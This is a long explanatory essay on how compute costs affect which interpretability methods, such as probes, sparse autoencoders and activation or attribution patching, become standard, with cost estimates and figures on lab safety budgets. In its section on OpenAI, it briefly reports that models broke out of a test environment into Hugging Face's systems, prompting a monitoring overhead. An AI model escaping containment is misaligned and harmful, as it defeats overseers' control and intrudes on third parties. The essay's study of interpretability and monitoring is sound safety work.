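# How Compute Budgets Shape Which Interpretability Methods Become Standard Practice

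## What interpretability methods cost and how the cost is counted

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, by looking at more than its output. Developers design the training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually and that mean nothing to a person reading them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Much of the work on this gap is motivated by safety, since a model can behave well in tests for reasons that would not hold elsewhere.

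Interpretability researchers have changed their preferred tools several times. Simple classifiers known as probes were popular between 2016 and 2019, a research programme on "circuits" took shape around 2020, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. These tools differ greatly in how much compute they need. Some take seconds once the model has processed its text, while others need a noticeable fraction of the compute used to train the model. No one has the resources to use every tool on every model, so compute budgets have some influence on which tools become routine. It is hard to judge how much influence without knowing what each method does and what units its resource use is measured in.

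### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. Each block adds its result to the token's residual stream, a running total passed from the first layer to the last.

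Parameters are the numbers set during training, mostly matrix entries, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input, one list per layer per token, so they change with the input. Most interpretability methods work on activations, which are hard to interpret because models represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons (the single units of a feed-forward block). As a result, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

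### The families of methods

Researchers can start from a concept and look for where the model represents it, or divide the model into parts and work out what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits the second approach into three steps, which are decomposing the network, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. Validation matters most for how much compute the approach needs, and it is the easiest step to skip.

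Researchers who start from a concept usually use a linear probe. They label some texts, say as honest or deceptive, collect the model's activations on them, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A good score means that the information is present in the activations, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces that activation with its value from another input, and measures how the output changes.

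A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent the activations of one layer as a few active items, or latents, from a large dictionary, while the model stays frozen. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the SAE computes latents z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) from an activation h, where σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. It then reconstructs the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty for using too many latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

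A transcoder has the same structure but approximates a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. Researchers can then follow a computation from latent to latent and trace a circuit, the set of components and links that produces a given behaviour. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can write to every later layer.

Training-data attribution identifies the training documents that pushed a model towards an output. Gradient-based versions estimate how the parameters would shift if a document had more or less weight in training, while other versions retrain the model on different subsets of the data. The last family of methods uses its compute during training, when developers make the model easier to read, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero or adding a module of named concepts. Such modules make up a smaller share of larger models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable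 Language Models* (2026), the concept module falls from about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model to under 1% at frontier scale.

### Counting in FLOPs

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so reading costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training must also work out how the error would change with each parameter and each activation. Each of those two calculations costs about as much as the reading, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this count, and it gives the two rules that nearly everyone uses:

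- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- reading ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read

The rules leave out the compute used to compare tokens inside attention. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that this compute equals the rest only when the text has eight times as many tokens as the activation list has numbers, or about 64,000 tokens for a list of 8,000 numbers. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so only those parameters count. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, puts the constant between 5 and 8 and uses 6. That is precise enough to compare methods whose compute differs a thousandfold.

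Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the figure that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) also gives for a model of this size. Converting this to hours requires the speed the hardware reaches in practice. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips, a common data-centre processor, amount to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per hour, so the small model takes just under 70 GPU-hours to train. A university group running short, untidy jobs would probably get fewer FLOPs from each GPU-hour.

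Suppose a researcher wants to analyse this model on 100 million tokens. Running the model on them takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about seven minutes on one chip. If each activation has 2,000 numbers, a linear probe has some 2,000 parameters, and fitting it adds almost no compute. An SAE with a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation has 128,000 latents and roughly 500 million parameters, half as many as the model. Training it on the same tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If the model has sixteen layers and each gets its own SAE, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or three GPU-hours, which is 4% of the compute used to train the model.

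Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Researchers often experiment on the Pythia models, which were all trained on 300 billion tokens, as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes when it reports its own compute use as fractions of pretraining compute. For a 1-billion-parameter model with that much training, the same sixteen SAEs would take the equivalent of 0.3% of pretraining compute, though the absolute amount of compute they require would be unchanged.

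### Four kinds of cost

The three GPU-hours in the example are a fixed cost, because someone must spend them once before anyone can use the SAEs on that model. The marginal cost, which is the compute for each further prompt, is then little more than that of running the model on the prompt. Patching needs almost no preparation, but testing every layer at every position of a 50-token prompt takes 16 × 50 = 800 runs of the model, and another prompt of the same length takes 800 more.

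A third cost is the reference test, a stricter check that takes more resources and shows whether a less demanding method's answers are right. Researchers often cut back here too. The original method for scoring a written explanation of a latent used the explanation to predict the latent's activations, then compared them with the real ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call that method expensive and mostly use a less expensive one, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Earlier work had found that the two scores correlate.

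Labour is the fourth cost, and it can exceed the others. No team can describe tens of thousands of latents by hand, so Heap and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write the explanations and score them. Such a model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to read one token. On the reasonable assumption that each latent needs 10,000 tokens of examples and scoring, all 128,000 latents of a single SAE would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 1.5 times the compute used to train the billion-parameter model. Heap and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 latents per SAE.

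Which teams can use a method depends on how its compute is split between a fixed amount for preparation and a marginal amount for each analysis. In a hypothetical example, each team runs 100 analyses. Method A takes 10,000 GPU-hours to prepare, which one organisation does before giving the result away, and then 1 GPU-hour per analysis. Method B takes 100 GPU-hours to prepare, which every team does for itself, and then 11 GPU-hours per analysis.

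| Teams | Method A, total GPU-hours | Method B, total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

A is a poor choice for a team working alone. If fifty teams share its initial 10,000 GPU-hours of computation, A takes 3 GPU-hours per analysis, compared with 12 for B. Sharing requires someone to run that computation first and release the result, and all fifty teams to study the same model. The computation has to be repeated when a new model replaces that one.

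### What "more reliable" means, and why it costs extra

A method that uses little compute isn't useful if its answers are wrong, so comparing methods by compute also requires a standard of quality. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, not just something that correlates with it. It is stable if researchers get it again after changing the random seed or the sample of data. It has passed an intervention test if someone altered the component in question and the output changed as predicted. One method is more reliable than another when its explanations do better on these three criteria.

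The plausibility of an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the day found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many statistical tests at once. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. They cite cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of networks that had random parameters and had learned nothing.

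Méloux and colleagues demonstrate their test on BERT, an older language model, using sentences from film reviews. Probes on an untrained BERT could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, so the fair comparison for a trained model is an untrained copy of it. They fit the same probe on B randomised copies and compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model. With 100 copies and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

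Probing can still be informative. When the same team probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of place names, the final layers clearly outperformed their random counterparts. A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because much of it is in the tokens themselves and random layers preserve it. But a good score does not by itself show that the model has learned to compute something.

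SAEs have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. The explanation scores for the two groups were often close, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The groups did differ in how closely their latents were tied to particular tokens. Latents from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So the SAEs had picked up something real in the trained models that the standard explanation score could not show.

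Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the random seed, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The latents that almost never reappeared contributed little to the reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 30% of latents were shared between seeds. The setups differ, so neither figure applies to SAEs in general, but a researcher who trains a single SAE cannot tell which of its latents would reappear with a different seed.

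A circuit that looks faithful may be one of several that do. Méloux and colleagues give a toy case in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The two can be told apart by forcing A on while the input is off, which turns the real output on but leaves it off in the B-only circuit. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the possible circuits, and each attempt requires another run of the model.

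Méloux and colleagues argue that these checks add less compute than one might fear. Twenty random copies are enough to reach p < 0.05, some controls need one pass through the model or less, and researchers can reuse activations they have already stored. This is convincing for probes, because twenty more of them take almost no compute. But such controls multiply the compute of whatever method they check. In the sixteen-layer example, twenty more sets of SAEs would take nearly 60 GPU-hours, most of what it took to train the model. A sensible researcher would check one layer, which takes about six GPU-hours, and accept knowing less about the other fifteen.

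### Signs that a method is standard practice

A method is standard practice when people use it by default in release decisions, in deployment or in most published research. For release decisions, the signs are that the method appears repeatedly in the safety reports developers publish with new models, and that the case for release relies on its results. In deployment, the sign is that the method runs on live traffic and someone acts on what it flags, though outsiders often learn of this only if the company chooses to tell them.

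The use of methods is easier to count in research. Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers and tag each with the methods it used, but they chose work that puts interpretability to practical use, so their list will undercount pure analysis. Less formal signs that a method has become standard include maintained software, downloadable pretrained SAEs, and reviewers who ask why an author left the method out.

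These measures can give different results. A method may appear often in journals but never run in a product, because an author spends the marginal compute on a few thousand runs, whereas a company spends it on every query.

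## What laboratories and universities can spend on analysis

Whether an analysis that takes 500 GPU-hours is feasible depends on who runs it. The largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of chips, while an academic researcher often has about four. Neither group publishes much about what it spends on interpretability. The available figures cover safety research as a whole at companies and AI research of every kind at universities. These figures are rough, but they are still useful because the methods differ so much in cost.

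### Anthropic's 6%

The most specific number from a company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Within the research that AI systems led, the share was about 12%.

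Anthropic calculated the 6% figure itself, using a classifier to sort its compute into categories. To check it, outsiders would need the category definitions and a rerun of the classifier on a random subsample, according to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

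Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because its definition of safety research excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. The company also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure the share of effort. This applies strongly to interpretability, where a researcher can spend weeks on probes that take minutes to run.

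Anthropic gave no separate figure for interpretability. Some of that spending may fall outside the 6%, since a study of why a model fails at arithmetic could help developers fix the failure. Westover and Sheffield (2026) had the same trouble classifying research in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which sought a definition that could support limits on AI development. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity by its real effect, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Applying their rule to a budget would shift some interpretability spending into capabilities.

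A single week is also a short sample. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute a week and everyone else in research uses 94. If a new training run adds 100 units, the safety share falls from 6% to 3%, although safety researchers still use 6 units. The share returns to 6% when the run ends. A year of weekly figures would show whether 6% is typical, but not how much compute that percentage represents. A small share of a very large research budget can exceed all the compute a university owns.

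### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Interpretability was part of the team's plan. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that its allocation never came close to 20%.

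The promise was smaller than it sounded because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's stock of chips doubles every year, 20% of its 2023 stock is only 2.5% of what it has three years later. Even if kept in full, the promise could therefore have amounted to less than Anthropic's 6% by the summer of 2026. The two percentages also have different denominators, since OpenAI's covered all its compute, including what it used to serve customers, while Anthropic's covers only research and development.

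In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is separate from the pledge, because it is an overhead on some of the company's work rather than a share of its total compute. Little of the overhead is likely to be interpretability in the sense of examining activations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

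Still, the overhead gives some indication of what a company will pay. OpenAI introduced the system after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. It said it would not bill customers for the extra compute. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly refused GPUs to a research team, but it accepted a 20% overhead once there was a concrete incident to prevent. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a breakdown of their compute that would allow a comparison, though Lifland (2026) calls for all frontier companies to report one in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

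### What academic researchers have

The best recent survey of academic hardware is in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). In April 2024, about 50 AI researchers reported what hardware they could use for a single project. 85% had no budget for cloud computing and relied on whatever their institution had installed. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) uses the same survey and reports that the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. Its reliance on the 2024 survey suggests that newer data are scarce.

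The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample is small and not random. People who feel short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. An earlier, larger survey had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 62% of the language-technology researchers it surveyed in universities and companies had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, or 6.6% of respondents (which implies about 227 in total), had access to 85.6% of all the GPUs reported, while 87.8% of respondents shared 9.7% of the GPUs, an average of five to six each.

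Lack of compute had prevented 57.4% of the participants from running some experiments. Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running experiments, presumably because they picked problems their machines could handle. If academics do this too, surveys will understate how much hardware shapes research, because researchers won't report a shortage for experiments they never considered.

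Shared national computers help some groups more than others. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national resources there and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

Limited hardware helps explain why interpretability researchers often study small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents software for examining models and a service that hosts large ones remotely, surveyed the models used in interpretability papers and found that most of the work concerned models far smaller than the best available at the time. More recent experiments have often used small models too. Heap and colleagues studied models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in 2025, and in 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a model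 from 2019. Small models are also simpler, come with ready-made tools, and let researchers compare results with earlier papers, so hardware is only one explanation for their use.

### Eight GPUs for a month

A group with eight A100 data-centre GPUs for thirty days is better off than most. *$100K or 100 Days* lists the A100 at $19,000, with 80 GB of memory and a peak speed of 310 trillion FLOPs per second. If the group reaches about a third of that speed, each GPU-hour yields about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Over the month, the group has 5,760 GPU-hours, or about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

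The group wants to study two models with dimensions common among open models. The smaller has 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, with 2,304 numbers in each activation and 9,216 neurons per layer. The larger has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers in each activation and 28,672 neurons per layer. Each SAE has a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation, as in the earlier example, but trains on 1 billion tokens, which is closer to what researchers use for SAEs they intend to keep.

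| Task | 2 billion parameters, GPU-hours | 70 billion parameters, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations for probes from 10,000 texts of 200 tokens | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Patch every layer at every position of one 50-token prompt | 0.0007 | 0.08 |
| Patch every neuron at every position of the same prompt | 7 | 2,200 |
| Train an SAE on one layer | 22 | 530 |
| Train an SAE on every layer | 380 | 22,000 |

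The group has enough compute to use probes on either model. Even with the larger one, it could collect a new dataset of activations every hour and leave most of its GPUs idle. It should save activations at only one position per text, which takes 13 GB for all 80 layers, because saving them for every token would take 2.6 TB.

The compute needed for patching depends more on the size of the pieces replaced than on the size of the model. In its month, the group could patch whole layers of the larger model on about 70,000 prompts. If it patched individual neurons instead, it could finish more than 800 prompts on the smaller model but only two on the larger, which is too few to establish anything general about a model.

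The gap between the two models is largest for SAEs. The group can cover all 26 layers of the smaller model in about two days. Covering all 80 layers of the larger one would take almost four months, so at the end of the month the group would have SAEs for about 21 of them. Limited memory accounts for nearly half of the four months. The model occupies 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Each SAE for it has 8.6 billion parameters and needs about 16 bytes for each of them during training, or 137 GB, because the training software also stores gradients and running averages. The eight GPUs have 640 GB in total, so they can train three SAEs at a time beside the model. Every further batch of three requires running the model over the billion tokens again, which takes 390 GPU-hours. The group could avoid these reruns by storing the activations, if it has 16 terabytes of disk for each layer.

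When compute is limited, reliability checks are dropped first. Repeating the 96-seed experiment on one layer would take the group about a week with the smaller model and four and a half months with the larger. A group with four A100s needs twice as long for most of these tasks. Training SAEs for every layer of the larger model, however, would take it nearly 15 months instead of almost four, because its 320 GB of memory can hold only one SAE at a time beside the model. A group with eight RTX 3090s, a desktop card that the survey lists at $1,300, has 192 GB in total, so it could load the larger model but could not train such an SAE beside it.

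The same job is small compared with the computation a company uses to train the model. If the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. SAEs for all 80 layers would add 0.13% to that total.

### Analysis and training compete for the same chips

Inside a laboratory, the relevant cost of a GPU-hour is its opportunity cost, or what the company gives up by not using it for something else. This can be well above the price of electricity and hardware. Training and analysing large models both require chips with a lot of memory and fast connections between them, so an interpretability team often asks for the same machines as the team training the next model.

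*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that gives a rough estimate of how much capabilities progress slows when a laboratory moves compute to safety research. Research needs people or AI systems to produce ideas and compute to test them, and neither is useful without the other. In the version Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a laboratory raised the safety share of its research compute from 6% to 20%, and none of the safety work helped capabilities, compute for capabilities would fall from 94% to 80% of the total. Progress would slow to (80/94)^0.45 ≈ 0.93 of its former rate, so a year's progress would take about four weeks longer.

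A four-week delay could erase the lead of a company that believes it is a month ahead of its rival, but the company would lose much less if every rival faced the same delay. The true delay may be shorter, since the exponents are estimates and some safety work helps capabilities.

The formula also implies that the pressure grows as AI systems take over more of the research. If labour doubles while compute stays the same, each additional GPU-hour produces 2^0.55 ≈ 1.5 times as much progress as before, so a lab gives up that much more progress for each one it assigns to the interpretability team. Interpretability researchers will also have more ideas to test, so they'll ask for more compute.

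Companies have so far eased the competition for compute by getting more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while. Once they use most of that supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as manufacturers make chips, and a larger budget for analysis is more likely to reduce the compute available for training.

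Chips are not always the main obstacle to methods that need a lot of compute. By the same formula, moving 0.13% of a laboratory's research compute to SAEs would slow its progress by less than a tenth of a percent. A company that skips such a project probably has other reasons too, such as a shortage of engineers, a release date that leaves no time for the analysis, or doubts about whether the results would change any decision. A change of plans can also suddenly free compute for other work. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, it used some of its compute for smaller training jobs and evaluations that tested its safeguards.

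## Exact interventions and the cheap estimates that replaced them

In a month, a research group with eight GPUs can patch every neuron of a 70-billion-parameter model on only two short prompts. Researchers who wanted that level of detail on large models mostly stopped running the experiment and began estimating its result from gradients. Similarly, researchers studying training data turned to estimates because the direct way to find out whether certain documents caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them. The stated reason for both changes was the compute required. The errors in these estimates vary a lot between tasks, so how far they can be trusted on a large model depends on whether someone still runs the exact test on that model.

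### One run per component

Given the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, should continue with two digits above 17. To find out which parts of the model handle this, a researcher first scores the model by the probability it gives to valid endings minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. She then runs it on a corrupted sentence whose first year ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings, and saves the activations. Finally, she reruns the original sentence once for each component, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the score drops, the component was passing on information about the 17.

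*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this search. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another. It starts at the output and works backwards, one edge at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from the corrupted sentence, then measures how far the predictions are from the intact model's. If cutting the edge adds less than a threshold τ to that distance, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

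Every edge needs its own forward pass, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, so one search of GPT-2 Small takes about 32,000 passes per prompt. Each pass over a 20-token prompt takes 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs, which puts the whole search at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or under two seconds on an A100 running at a third of its peak speed. In practice the search is slower because such a small model leaves most of the chip idle, and each new threshold requires a new search. Even so, the exact method was always feasible for GPT-2 Small.

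The compute needed to patch every component separately grows quickly with model size, because a larger model has more components and each run takes more compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One run on that prompt takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so patching each activation separately would take 3.9 × 10²³. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, so an exhaustive analysis of a single prompt would use two-thirds as much compute as training the model did. Reusing the computations from the layers below each patch would save about half of that. Doubling the prompt length would quadruple the total, because it doubles both the number of activations to patch and the compute for each run.

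### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces those billions of runs with three passes. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a component's activation a on the original and a′ on the corrupted one. A backward pass from the score M then gives the gradient ∂M/∂a, the rate at which the score would change with that activation. The estimated effect of the patch is

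(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

and the same three passes supply it for every component. Because the backward pass can skip the gradients for parameters, the total costs about as much as three forward passes, compared with 32,000 for the ACDC search.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, ranks all the edges by estimated effect and keeps the top k, so a researcher can try a different k without running the model again. It did better than ACDC, which Conmy had helped to develop, while using less compute, so the change was not purely a sacrifice of quality for speed. These comparisons are a weak test, however, because they rely on circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

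The estimate also restricts which metrics researchers can use. ACDC measures the distance from the intact model's predictions. This distance is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero, and the estimate would assign every edge an effect of zero. Syed and colleagues had to use task-specific scores instead.

ACDC also tests each edge with all its earlier cuts in place, while attribution patching considers each edge in the intact model. In the toy case where either A or B can turn the output on, patching one alone changes nothing, so attribution patching gives both an effect of zero. ACDC would remove one and keep the other, because the output would then depend on it.

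By 2026 many researchers were choosing among estimates and no longer considered the exact method. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which edits what models know, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which looks for the causes of inflated confidence, both describe activation patching as "faithful but computationally expensive" and then use a variant of edge attribution patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, presents attribution patching as a response to the computational burden of the standard procedure. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls attribution patching a standard tool in several lines of work, including Anthropic's attribution graphs.

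### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes what happens close to the current activation, but a patch can move the activation a long way. This often causes errors in attention. When only one token's score varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch lowers the score from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. This is 44 times too small and would make an important component look irrelevant.

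Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The fix takes less compute than two forward passes for all the attention heads combined.

Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation can make the gradient estimate fail. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05. If the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. They call the combination of the two repairs AtP\*. GradDrop helps less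 when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depends on the prompt.

Integrated gradients is a more general fix. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on blends of the corrupted and original inputs and add up the gradients. If the slope is flat at one end, the gradients in the middle still reflect the change. The method also fixes the zero-gradient problem that forced Syed and colleagues to change their score. Hanna and colleagues say the runtime is similar to that of edge attribution patching, since each step handles all the edges together.

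The following estimates are for Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt, with the A100 at a third of its peak speed.

| Method | Passes through the model | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching on every neuron | 2.7 billion | 1.1 million hours |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 4 seconds |
| Integrated gradients with ten steps | about 22 | 30 seconds |
| Attribution patching with both AtP\* repairs | about 85 | 2 minutes |

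Even the most expensive repair is negligible beside the exact test, so compute is a poor excuse for using the plain estimate.

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching for fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. The task seemed to matter more than the size of the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% both for the task with the years and for indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, but it was 53% for recalling facts. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit.

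Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch. They correct for it by adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of the score. The most careful version of the correction reduced the error from 20% to 3.5% on Llama's IOI task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

This correction is hard to justify as a way to save compute on single attention heads. By the paper's count, it takes one forward and two backward passes for each head, whereas patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. The paper's version of integrated gradients takes even more compute, about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model, because it treats each head separately. A researcher who doubts the estimate for a particular head could patch that head exactly instead.

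### Exact tests on larger models

Kramár and colleagues recommended estimating all the effects, then patching the components with the largest estimates. This exposes components that only seemed important, but it can't reveal important ones that the estimates missed. So they also patched random groups of the remaining components to calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them. They tested their methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters, often using a single pair of prompts because measuring the true effects took so much compute.

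*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which runs the exact test on only 256 neurons per layer. It samples some of these from across the range of estimated effects and uses the median error in that sample to correct the estimates for all the unpatched neurons. It uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

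In one control experiment, they corrected the remaining estimates with the errors found among the largest ones, and the results got worse in eight of nine settings. On Gemma's IOI task, the average error nearly doubled. The neurons with the largest estimates, which researchers are most likely to verify, are thus a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest.

Guided-AP can also estimate a component's typical error from some prompts and use that estimate to correct results on others. The initial measurements are made only once, and on some tasks this saves compute overall after 500 to 2,700 prompts. Whether the correction helps may depend on the task. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task for one model.

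To calculate these figures, Zhang and colleagues needed the true effects, so they ran the exact test on a 32-billion-parameter model. They tested three of its 64 layers on 10 to 40 prompts per task, and each prompt required about 77,000 patched runs. Researchers therefore still use the exact test on fairly large open models, but only on a sample of layers and prompts. Published checks of this kind do not cover frontier models, which are much larger.

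### A stricter test and a looser one

Patching shows that a component matters, but not that a researcher's account of what it does is right. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests that account. The researcher must specify which inputs each component should treat alike. If a head supposedly passes on only the last two digits of a year, its activations for 1517 and 1617 should be interchangeable. The test makes such swaps throughout the model at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

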